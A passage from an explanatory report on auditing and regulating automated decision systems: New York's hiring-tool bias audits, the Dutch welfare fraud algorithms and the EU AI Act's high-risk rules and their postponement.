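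The same uncertainty affects the results that employers publish. The reports in this study contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. In interviews cited by Wright and colleagues, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with low ratios before their study began, though they don't know why.

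Employers have a motive to hide bad results, because a published low ratio could help someone suing them for discrimination. If DCWP fined an employer the maximum for one violation a day, a year of not publishing would cost $547,500, but a lawsuit could cost much more. Suppose 50 of 100 audited tools had a low ratio, and employers published every good result but only one in ten bad ones. Only 5 of the 55 published audits, or 9%, would show a low ratio.

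Wright and colleagues would reduce employers' discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Employers would then have to pay for audits of some tools that hardly affect who gets hired, but applicants and inspectors could tell whether an audit should exist.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP had looked at the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

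Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Both work for DCI, which sells bias audits and carried out the HireVue audits with the repeated results, so they have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. Some of the 17 might also turn out to be lawful. But DCWP's staff had neither followed their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, so they probably missed real violations.

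DCWP took the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, who had been looking for published audits. It therefore checked only companies that had made some effort to comply. An employer that had posted nothing faced no review unless somebody complained.

Hoodline (2026) reports that, according to the Comptroller, DCWP had received only two complaints about these tools. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, three-quarters never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Lost calls probably don't explain such a low number, though. If three-quarters of real complaints had also been lost, receiving two would suggest that only about eight people had tried to complain. A more likely explanation is that rejected applicants seldom know whether software ranked them, let alone how much weight the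 employer gave the ranking. The low number is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and consult the technology office. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches that no one had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises, because handling complaints better will achieve little if applicants can't tell when to complain.

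### Enforcement in 2026

Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. The briefing advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

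It is unclear whether DCWP has brought any case under Local Law 144 since Levine arrived. In February, DCWP (2026) announced notices to more than 270 employment agencies, but these were part of a campaign against agencies that prey on job seekers and were unrelated to hiring software. A supposed June change to the audit rules is unconfirmed, and *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP's page on the law, describes the original duties.

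New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. A Council bill introduced in May would create an office within DCWP to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI, run an online portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement. As Hoodline describes it, the office would still depend largely on complaints.

### False comfort or a fair start

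When the law took effect, some journalists wrote that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. Gerchick and colleagues found vendors and auditors making similar claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Applicants who believed these claims would be worse informed than if they had never seen an audit.

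Even a careful audit under Local Law 144 covers only sex and race, not age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, and a Local Law 144 audit would not have tested for that. The audit also does not test whether a tool picks good workers. Software that rejected people at random would be useless, but its impact ratios would be close to 1 in a large sample.

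Defenders of the law can argue that a cheap, limited duty is better than none. Wright and colleagues criticise the law but think it could still make employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports employers pulling back from these tools. The audits have also given researchers their first substantial set of results to criticise.

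Whether applicants gain when employers give up a tool depends on what replaces it. If women's impact ratio was 0.85 under the software and is 0.7 under the recruiters who replace it, the law has made things worse, and nobody will know because the law doesn't require audits of recruiters. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers should also report results for the alternative, which would improve on rules that make only the software look suspect.

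On the evidence so far, the law does too little, mainly because employers decide whether it covers them, auditors may use data that have little to do with the employer, and the city rarely checks compliance. The law also ignores how the software works, but this is a smaller weakness. An auditor with complete records and the employer's real cut-off could find a large racial gap in an opaque model as easily as in a readable one, although finding its cause might take deeper access.

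Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, which vary greatly in cost. Employers could, at little cost, register each audit with the city before using a tool, keep old versions online and publish results in a standard format. Auditors could just as cheaply explain where their data came from and report what happened to applicants of unknown sex or race. Covering more groups or giving auditors deeper access to the software would cost more. The researchers also want clear rules on how auditors reach an overall verdict, disclosure of who at the company acts on the results, and visible penalties. They warn that many of these changes would be hard to make and that all ten together would probably not be enough.

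Wright and colleagues suggest adding a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. Under a strict pass mark of 0.8, some fair employers with few applicants would fail, and others would be tempted to pick flattering data. The city could instead treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate, roughly as the federal guidelines do. It could also require employers to declare which hiring tools they use and why they consider any of them exempt. Inspectors could then check a random sample of those declarations without waiting for a complaint.

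## Welfare fraud algorithms in the Netherlands

When Amsterdam built a model to screen welfare applications, it asked whether its caseworkers treated applicants more fairly than the model did. New York's law doesn't require anyone to make the equivalent comparison between recruiters and hiring software. Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because Dutch authorities had spent most of the 2010s using risk models on people receiving benefits, with little outside checking. One of those models played a part in a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

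### The childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax authority, used a risk model to choose which claims for childcare and housing benefit its staff should check by hand. A letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), describes the monthly routine:

1. The model gave each pending claim a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of an error. The average was 0.05.
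2. The office picked the highest scores, as many as its staff had time for, and held back the new payment or the requested increase.
3. An employee who knew neither the score nor the reason for it checked the claim against the law, and asked for documents if something looked wrong.
4. The employee approved, changed or stopped the benefit.

The office had trained the model on thousands of correct and incorrect claims. One input was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, and lacking it raised the score. The office removed this input from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019. A second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), reports that another input, meant to show how long someone had been in the country, was also linked to nationality. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch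 nationality were overrepresented among those the model selected.

Selection alone caused a delay, which could last months for a new claim. The larger losses came from how officials applied the law. Until the end of 2019, they could stop a family's childcare benefit and reclaim it because a document was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own share of the costs. A family that received €10,000 and underpaid its share by €200 could therefore have to repay the full benefit. Officials also lost documents that parents had sent in.

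Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives the results of 26,054 childcare benefit checks on cases selected by the risk classification model between 2014 and 2019. Staff stopped the benefit in 39% of them and reduced it in 24%. In about two-thirds of the stopped cases, staff had asked for documents but never sent a reminder. Under rules like these, a more accurate model could have done more damage, because it would have selected more cases with small mistakes for officials to punish.

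In the same data, 5,439 of the roughly 80,000 people the model selected for either benefit were later recognised as victims, definitively or provisionally. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000. On those figures, the model selected only about one victim in six. It may have affected a larger share, because the data leave out 2013 and the office also passed the model's scores to its fraud investigators, which the ministry at first denied.

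The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, later compared 1,200 cases selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways. Its *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which two outside professors checked, found no sign that staff had treated the model's cases more harshly. Among childcare claimants who had not fully answered a request for documents, staff sent reminders to 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the other. But the agency was studying its own conduct, staff had also considered the other childcare cases high-risk, and the housing comparison turned out to be unsuitable. The study suggests that staff were harsh whether or not the model had selected a case, but the model still influenced who was treated that way. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

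Outside scrutiny came slowly. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality input in 2013 and, after hearing the office's explanation, said the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, started an inquiry after a tip in April 2017 and reported in July 2020 that the office had processed nationality unlawfully. Its chairman said the tax authority had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The office had already stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints.

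### The SyRI ruling

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a legal scheme that let government bodies combine their records and search them for signs of fraud. Officials could use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. Someone whose data scored above a cut-off could become the subject of a "risk report", which the authorities could keep for two years without telling that person.

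Civil society groups, a trade union and two individuals challenged the scheme. The Hague District Court held that it violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Secrecy affected the judges' reasoning. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, while the claimants described something closer to a self-learning system. The judges could not establish which description was accurate because the state refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. Someone named in a report could hardly contest it without knowing what had triggered it. The authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the judges couldn't assess whether safeguards against bias were adequate without seeing the model.

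The judges also objected that no independent body reviewed a project before it began. The group that advised on projects consisted of representatives of agencies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice wasn't binding.

In the SyRI judgment, the judges accepted that fighting fraud justified some intrusion and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. They did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or had discriminated. They also left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for a lack of insight into the model, so a confidential review by independent experts might have helped the state's case. The judges weighed the secrecy together with the amount of data and the lack of an outside check, which is a better argument than treating any opaque system as dangerous. If the state described SyRI accurately, the system was not too complex for an expert to examine,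 and officials could have allowed this at any time.

### The audit of Rotterdam's model

In 2021 the finance ministry told parliament that it could not hand over the benefits model because it had no way to convert the software into readable documents automatically. A year later, Rotterdam gave journalists a working copy of its own welfare fraud model.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, had asked governments across Europe for such material and spent nearly two years getting it. Rotterdam supplied the source code, the list of inputs, performance evaluations and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data but sent charts of the data in a web file. By mistake, the file's code contained the actual records of 12,707 people, without names. The journalists kept the records for their analysis, but they never obtained the column showing which of those people investigators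 had found breaking the rules.

The city had used the model since 2017 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated around 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The 2020–2021 version combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and used 315 inputs. WIRED's article on the audit, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), reports that 54 of the inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. In one field, the software converted any comment to a 1 and a blank to a 0. A comment that someone showed a desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect as a comment that they showed none.

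The journalists first compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. They then isolated individual inputs by making two copies of the records, setting everyone to male in one and female in the other, and running both through the model. With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor instead of good made a high-risk score 2.2 times as likely. Parents were heavily overrepresented in the high-risk group, but having one child made little difference by itself, so most of the gap came from other characteristics that are more common among parents.

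An auditor with black-box access could also have run the paired test, given realistic records to submit. The training data showed a fault that scores alone would not have explained. The model gave young people the highest scores, but it had learned this pattern, its most influential, from data that included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

Rotterdam's evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In random checks, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, sometimes by honest mistake. If "more accurate" means that flagged people were 50% more likely to have broken a rule, about 32 of every 100 people flagged had broken one and 68 had not. One expert called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh given these figures, but the model is still a poor basis for searching people's homes.

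The journalists could show that the model flagged women and migrants more often, but without the missing column they could not show whether it wrongly flagged them more often. Rotterdam accepted their general findings and said its own tests had shown similar bias. The city had suspended the model in 2021, after outside criticism and four changes to the inputs, so the audit explained a failure the city had already acted on. The code also contained a test for overrepresented groups that the city had never run, although it had run similar tests.

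### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace a caseworker's first review of new welfare applications and decide which ones to send to investigators. Investigators could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home. More than half of their investigations found nothing wrong, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

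The city chose an interpretable model, as Rudin would recommend. This "explainable boosting machine" calculates each input's contribution separately and adds them up, so staff can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. It used 15 inputs, including previous benefits and the number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Any application scoring above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

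Officials then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version, which work out roughly as follows:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags, per 100 flags | 40 | 33 |
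| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants with nothing to investigate | 26 | 44 |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If it had cut the wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000 without losing any correct ones, 28% of the flags on them would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. The gap on the third measure, the share of flags that are wrong, would have grown from about 6 percentage points to 12.

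In a test on past applications in 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

The city corrected the nationality bias by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western nationals' past cases that had deserved investigation, and more weight to Western nationals' cases that had. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The nationality gap nearly disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap grew between parents and other applicants, a difference the city had not examined.

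### The clients' council objects

The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and advocates, did not. The council first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, and its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as valuable. But in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end because it affected citizens' fundamental rights, and argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

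The arithmetic partly supports the council. In 1,000 applications, a model that caught all 30 frauds and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would still flag about 48 honest applicants. But the city was also looking for serious mistakes, which are more common than fraud, and caseworkers were already screening every application. The council's objection therefore also applied to the existing process. Council member Anke van der Vliet told the journalists that they had always considered that process discriminatory.

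Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality might balance the totals while the model still treated migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, unfairly. The city could test some of these combinations, but each further split leaves fewer people in each group and makes bias harder to distinguish from chance.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

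In mid-2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The municipality's public description of the project gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

The model flagged more people than the old process, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. This was partly because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A threshold that suited the training data was therefore too low for ordinary applicants, though the city could have raised it. The bias was harder to explain, because it had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

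A pilot of this size can't measure such gaps precisely. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The sources also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. MIT Technology Review's article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which prevented a direct comparison.

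The project team wanted to test for about another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The journalists could check this history because the city gave them several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals for each group. This let the journalists examine real outcomes, but they had to trust the city's figures. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

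### Successful oversight or a lost opportunity

On one reading, oversight worked. The city set two tests in advance, fairness and better detection, and stopped after a few months when the model failed both. The benefits office, by contrast, had run its model for more than six years. The city's readable model made it easier to see what affected a score, but staff found the bias by counting outcomes.

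Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, is more critical of the decision to end the pilot, which returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city itself had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Zerilli and colleagues warned against this kind of double standard, in which algorithms are judged more strictly than people.

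Both readings are partly right. Groot Wassink had good grounds to withdraw a model that produced more investigations without finding errors more efficiently, but the evidence did not require the city to stop testing altogether. In 2022 its experts had rechecked flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants, and they could have tested a higher threshold the same way for another year. Checking a random sample of unflagged applications would also have shown what both the model and the caseworkers missed. The city underreacted to a bias it knew about when it stopped measuring its caseworkers, and that was a bigger mistake than dropping the software.

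Amnesty International goes further than Amsterdam did, arguing that governments should not use AI for decisions like these at all. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview from April 2026, the researcher Hilde Weerts calls the question difficult and suggests that preventing fraud might be a better use of effort. A permanent ban would be hard to justify from Smart Check alone, since one failed pilot with a badly set threshold is weak evidence of what a better model could do. But a city also has to consider whether another attempt is worth the money, and de Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

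### The algorithm register and the coordinating supervisor

The scandals also led to two national measures. In December 2022 the government opened a public register where ministries, municipalities and other public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The entry for Smart Check covers its purpose, its 15 inputs and the plan for the pilot. Residents can learn from an entry like this that a system exists, and journalists can ask about it, but they can't detect bias from a description. To do that, Lighthouse Reports needed the models and the outcomes for each group.

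Registration was voluntary, and the register began with large gaps. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the register. Some were experiments or internal tools with little effect on the public, so not all of the missing 95% were cause for concern. But agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Ministries aimed to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. It is unclear how many did, so in 2026 a system's absence from the register is still weak evidence that an agency doesn't use it. The EU's AI Act adds registration duties for public bodies.

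The coordinating supervisor is the data protection authority, which investigated the benefits office. Since January 2023 it has also been responsible for tracking risks from algorithms across sectors, publishing regular reports on them and helping other regulators agree on how to apply the rules. This role makes it easier to spot the same fault in a welfare office and a bank, but gives the authority no new power to inspect every system. Security Management's *Algoritmes en discriminatie hebben hoofdrol in privacytoezicht* reports that algorithms and discrimination still dominated the authority's work in 2023.

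Neither measure addresses the problem Amsterdam found in its own offices. The register lists algorithms, so it includes Smart Check, which the city no longer uses, but not the caseworkers who now decide whom to investigate.

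## The European Union's AI Act and platform audits

A welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably count as "high-risk" under the European Union's AI Act because it helps a public authority decide who gets benefits. The Act bases its duties on what a system is for, regardless of how opaque it is, so it would make no difference that city staff could read how the model worked. For most high-risk uses, the company that makes the system checks its own compliance. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms to pay for an outside audit every year.

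### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) creates four tiers:

- A few uses are illegal, such as inferring the emotions of pupils or workers without a medical or safety reason.
- High-risk uses are legal but come with extensive duties.
- Some systems have duties of openness towards the public. A chatbot, for example, must let people know that they are dealing with a machine. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that these duties apply from 2 August 2026.
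- Everything else, such as a spam filter, has almost no duties under the Act.

A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its provider (usually the company that develops it) intends it for a use listed in the Act's third annex. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, lists the four education uses: deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education suits someone, and detecting cheating in tests.

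Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the high-risk list, even if a person approves each output. In New York, an employer that treats a software ranking as one of four equal factors avoids the bias audit. On the Commission's reading, the same software would be high-risk in the EU however little weight the employer gave it.

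Providers can claim an exemption for a listed system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for a human assessment. A system that profiles people can't be exempt. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

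The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples, shows how fine these distinctions can be. Software that proposes exam grades is high-risk, but a calculator that averages grades is exempt. Software that watches for cheating during an exam is also high-risk, while a plagiarism checker for homework isn't on the list, even though a false accusation could hurt a student as much. The most doubtful example is a program that confirms or dispels an exam supervisor's suspicion of cheating. The Commission would exempt it as an improvement on finished human work, but a supervisor with only a hunch may let the program decide. The AI Accountability Lab had already asked the Commission to clarify undefined terms and contradictions in the criteria in its *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), which focuses on education.

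Because the Act assigns duties based on a system's use rather than its opacity, regulators don't have to measure how opaque a system is, and providers of unfair models can't escape their duties by making the models readable. But a harmful system escapes the high-risk duties if its use isn't listed, however opaque it is. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it doesn't cover a hand-written points system even if that system decides who gets welfare.

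### What the duties require

The provider has most of the duties. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

| Duty | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, reduces them, and tests the system against measures chosen in advance |
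| Data | The provider uses relevant and sufficiently representative data and checks them for bias |
| Records | The provider keeps technical documents for ten years, and the system logs its own operation |
| Transparency to users | The provider's instructions give the system's accuracy, known limits and, where appropriate, results for particular groups |
| Human oversight | The design lets a person understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it |
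| Accuracy | The system performs well enough for its purpose and withstands errors and attacks |
| Monitoring after sale | The provider collects and analyses data on performance for as long as the system is in use |
| Incident reports | The provider reports serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner for deaths and some other cases |
| Explanation | The deployer explains certain decisions to the people affected |

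A provider can meet all of these duties with a model whose workings nobody can understand. The system has to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, and good test results with clear instructions may be enough for that. The provider doesn't have to build an interpretable model for comparison, although Rudin's argument would suggest doing so.

The right to an explanation deals with opacity more directly than the AI Act's other provisions. RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces its wording. People can use the right if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision". This duty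 is vaguer than the one on American lenders, who must give the specific reasons they actually relied on. A deployer might try to satisfy the European duty with a general description that wouldn't help anyone find a mistake.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right to explanation will probably have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with an older right in EU data protection law.

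### Who checks compliance

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who must assess a high-risk system before it goes on sale. For listed uses outside biometrics, the provider does so alone. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and monitoring) meets the Act's requirements.
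2. It examines the technical documents to assess whether the AI system does too.
3. It verifies that the development process and the plans for monitoring match those documents.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. This self-assessment is a first-party audit, like a bank's validation of its own models, but the Act doesn't require the staff who do it to be independent of the developers. National authorities can later demand the documents and data, and in some cases the source code.

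Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may also assess themselves if they fully apply official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to carry out assessments. Notified bodies also assess AI in many regulated products. They can see far more than New York's bias auditors are required to. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, they can examine the training and test data and run their own tests. If that isn't enough, they can ask for the trained model and its parameters, which amounts to white-box access. But the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body.

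The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies. The shortage of assessors is a practical reason to begin with self-assessment. But the Commission will find it hard to judge how well self-assessment works unless authorities inspect a good sample of the results.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans work similarly.

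### An invented exam-scoring system

A model that marks essays in a school-leaving exam is high-risk under the AI Act because it evaluates what students have learned and its marks count towards their final results. It would still be high-risk if the exam board had an examiner approve every mark.

The company tests the model on 10,000 essays that two examiners have already marked. The model comes within one mark of their agreed result for 92% of the essays overall, but for only 76% of the 1,000 essays by pupils writing in their second language, compared with 94% of the rest. The company adds more essays by such pupils to the training data, which raises their figure to 88% and the overall figure to about 93.4%. It reports all three results in the instructions for the exam board.

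The company then assesses its own compliance, signs the declaration and registers the system. The exam board trains examiners to overrule the model. Examiners who see the model's mark first may simply agree with it, so the board also has them mark a random sample without seeing the model's marks.

The following year, the model's marks differ from the examiners' by more than one mark on 50 of 500 sampled essays. At the original error rate of 6.6%, the board would expect 33. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.066 × 0.934) = 5.6, so the excess is about three standard deviations, and an excess that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 300 samples. The company investigates and finds that pupils have started writing longer essays because they heard that the model gives longer essays higher marks. If the company retrains the model in a way it hadn't planned for, it probably has to repeat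 the assessment.

Suppose the company also finds that the model gives lower marks to disabled pupils who dictate their essays, in breach of discrimination law. That is a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The company has to report it to the national authority within 15 days. A pupil who failed can ask the exam board what part the model played.

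All of this depends on the company checking for such gaps itself. If it had never analysed the results separately for pupils writing in their second language, it could have signed the declaration on the basis of its 92% figure, and no outsider would have had to check. A notified body with access to the test data could have found the gap in an afternoon.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these high-risk duties applies to the exam company yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July and postponed them. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law register, has the official text, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the original Act. The main ones for oversight are:

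| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Plans for monitoring after sale | Compulsory template | Guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 |
| Registration of exempt systems | Full entry | Shorter entry |
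| Use of sensitive personal data to find bias | Providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions | Other providers and deployers too, under strict conditions |
| AI in machinery | Direct duties under the AI Act | Equivalent duties under machinery law |
| Systems built on a company's own general-purpose model | Shared supervision | Mostly supervised by the Commission's AI Office alone |

The provision on sensitive data could help auditors avoid a problem that weakened New York's audits, where many applicants' race or sex was unknown. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

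Most importantly, a high-risk system that reaches the market before its new deadline is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. If the exam company launches in November 2027 and sells only to private schools, it may never have to comply, but it must comply from the start if it launches the same product in January 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

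The Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Although it did not directly postpone the right to an explanation, that right will probably be of little use before December 2027 as a result.

### Whether the delay was justified

The official argument for delay is that companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to define how to test for it. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Most member states were late too. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact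 point for supervision was.

The Omnibus says these delays risked a significant increase in costs, but gives no figure. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. That is about €4,000 to €7,000 per system for a company that sells 50, but around €100,000 or more per system for one that sells two.

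These forecasts predate the Act's final form, so they are weak evidence of what companies would have paid in 2026. But they do suggest that small companies have the strongest complaint. A delay helps them only if standards arrive in the meantime and make compliance cheaper. The Omnibus helps them more by letting small and medium-sized companies use simplified quality management procedures.

The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have made the start date of the duties depend on when standards were ready. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties for listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that lawmakers replaced this arrangement with fixed dates. Companies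 can now plan, but they may face the same problem in December 2027 if the standards are still missing.

The case against delay is that people go without protection for another 16 months in areas such as hiring, credit and welfare. The exemption for existing systems makes part of that loss permanent. If companies launch 300 listed systems a year, the delay exempts another 400, apart from those that change significantly or serve public authorities. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid redesigning a system later, even if the redesign would make it fairer. Companies that prepared for the original date gain nothing from it.

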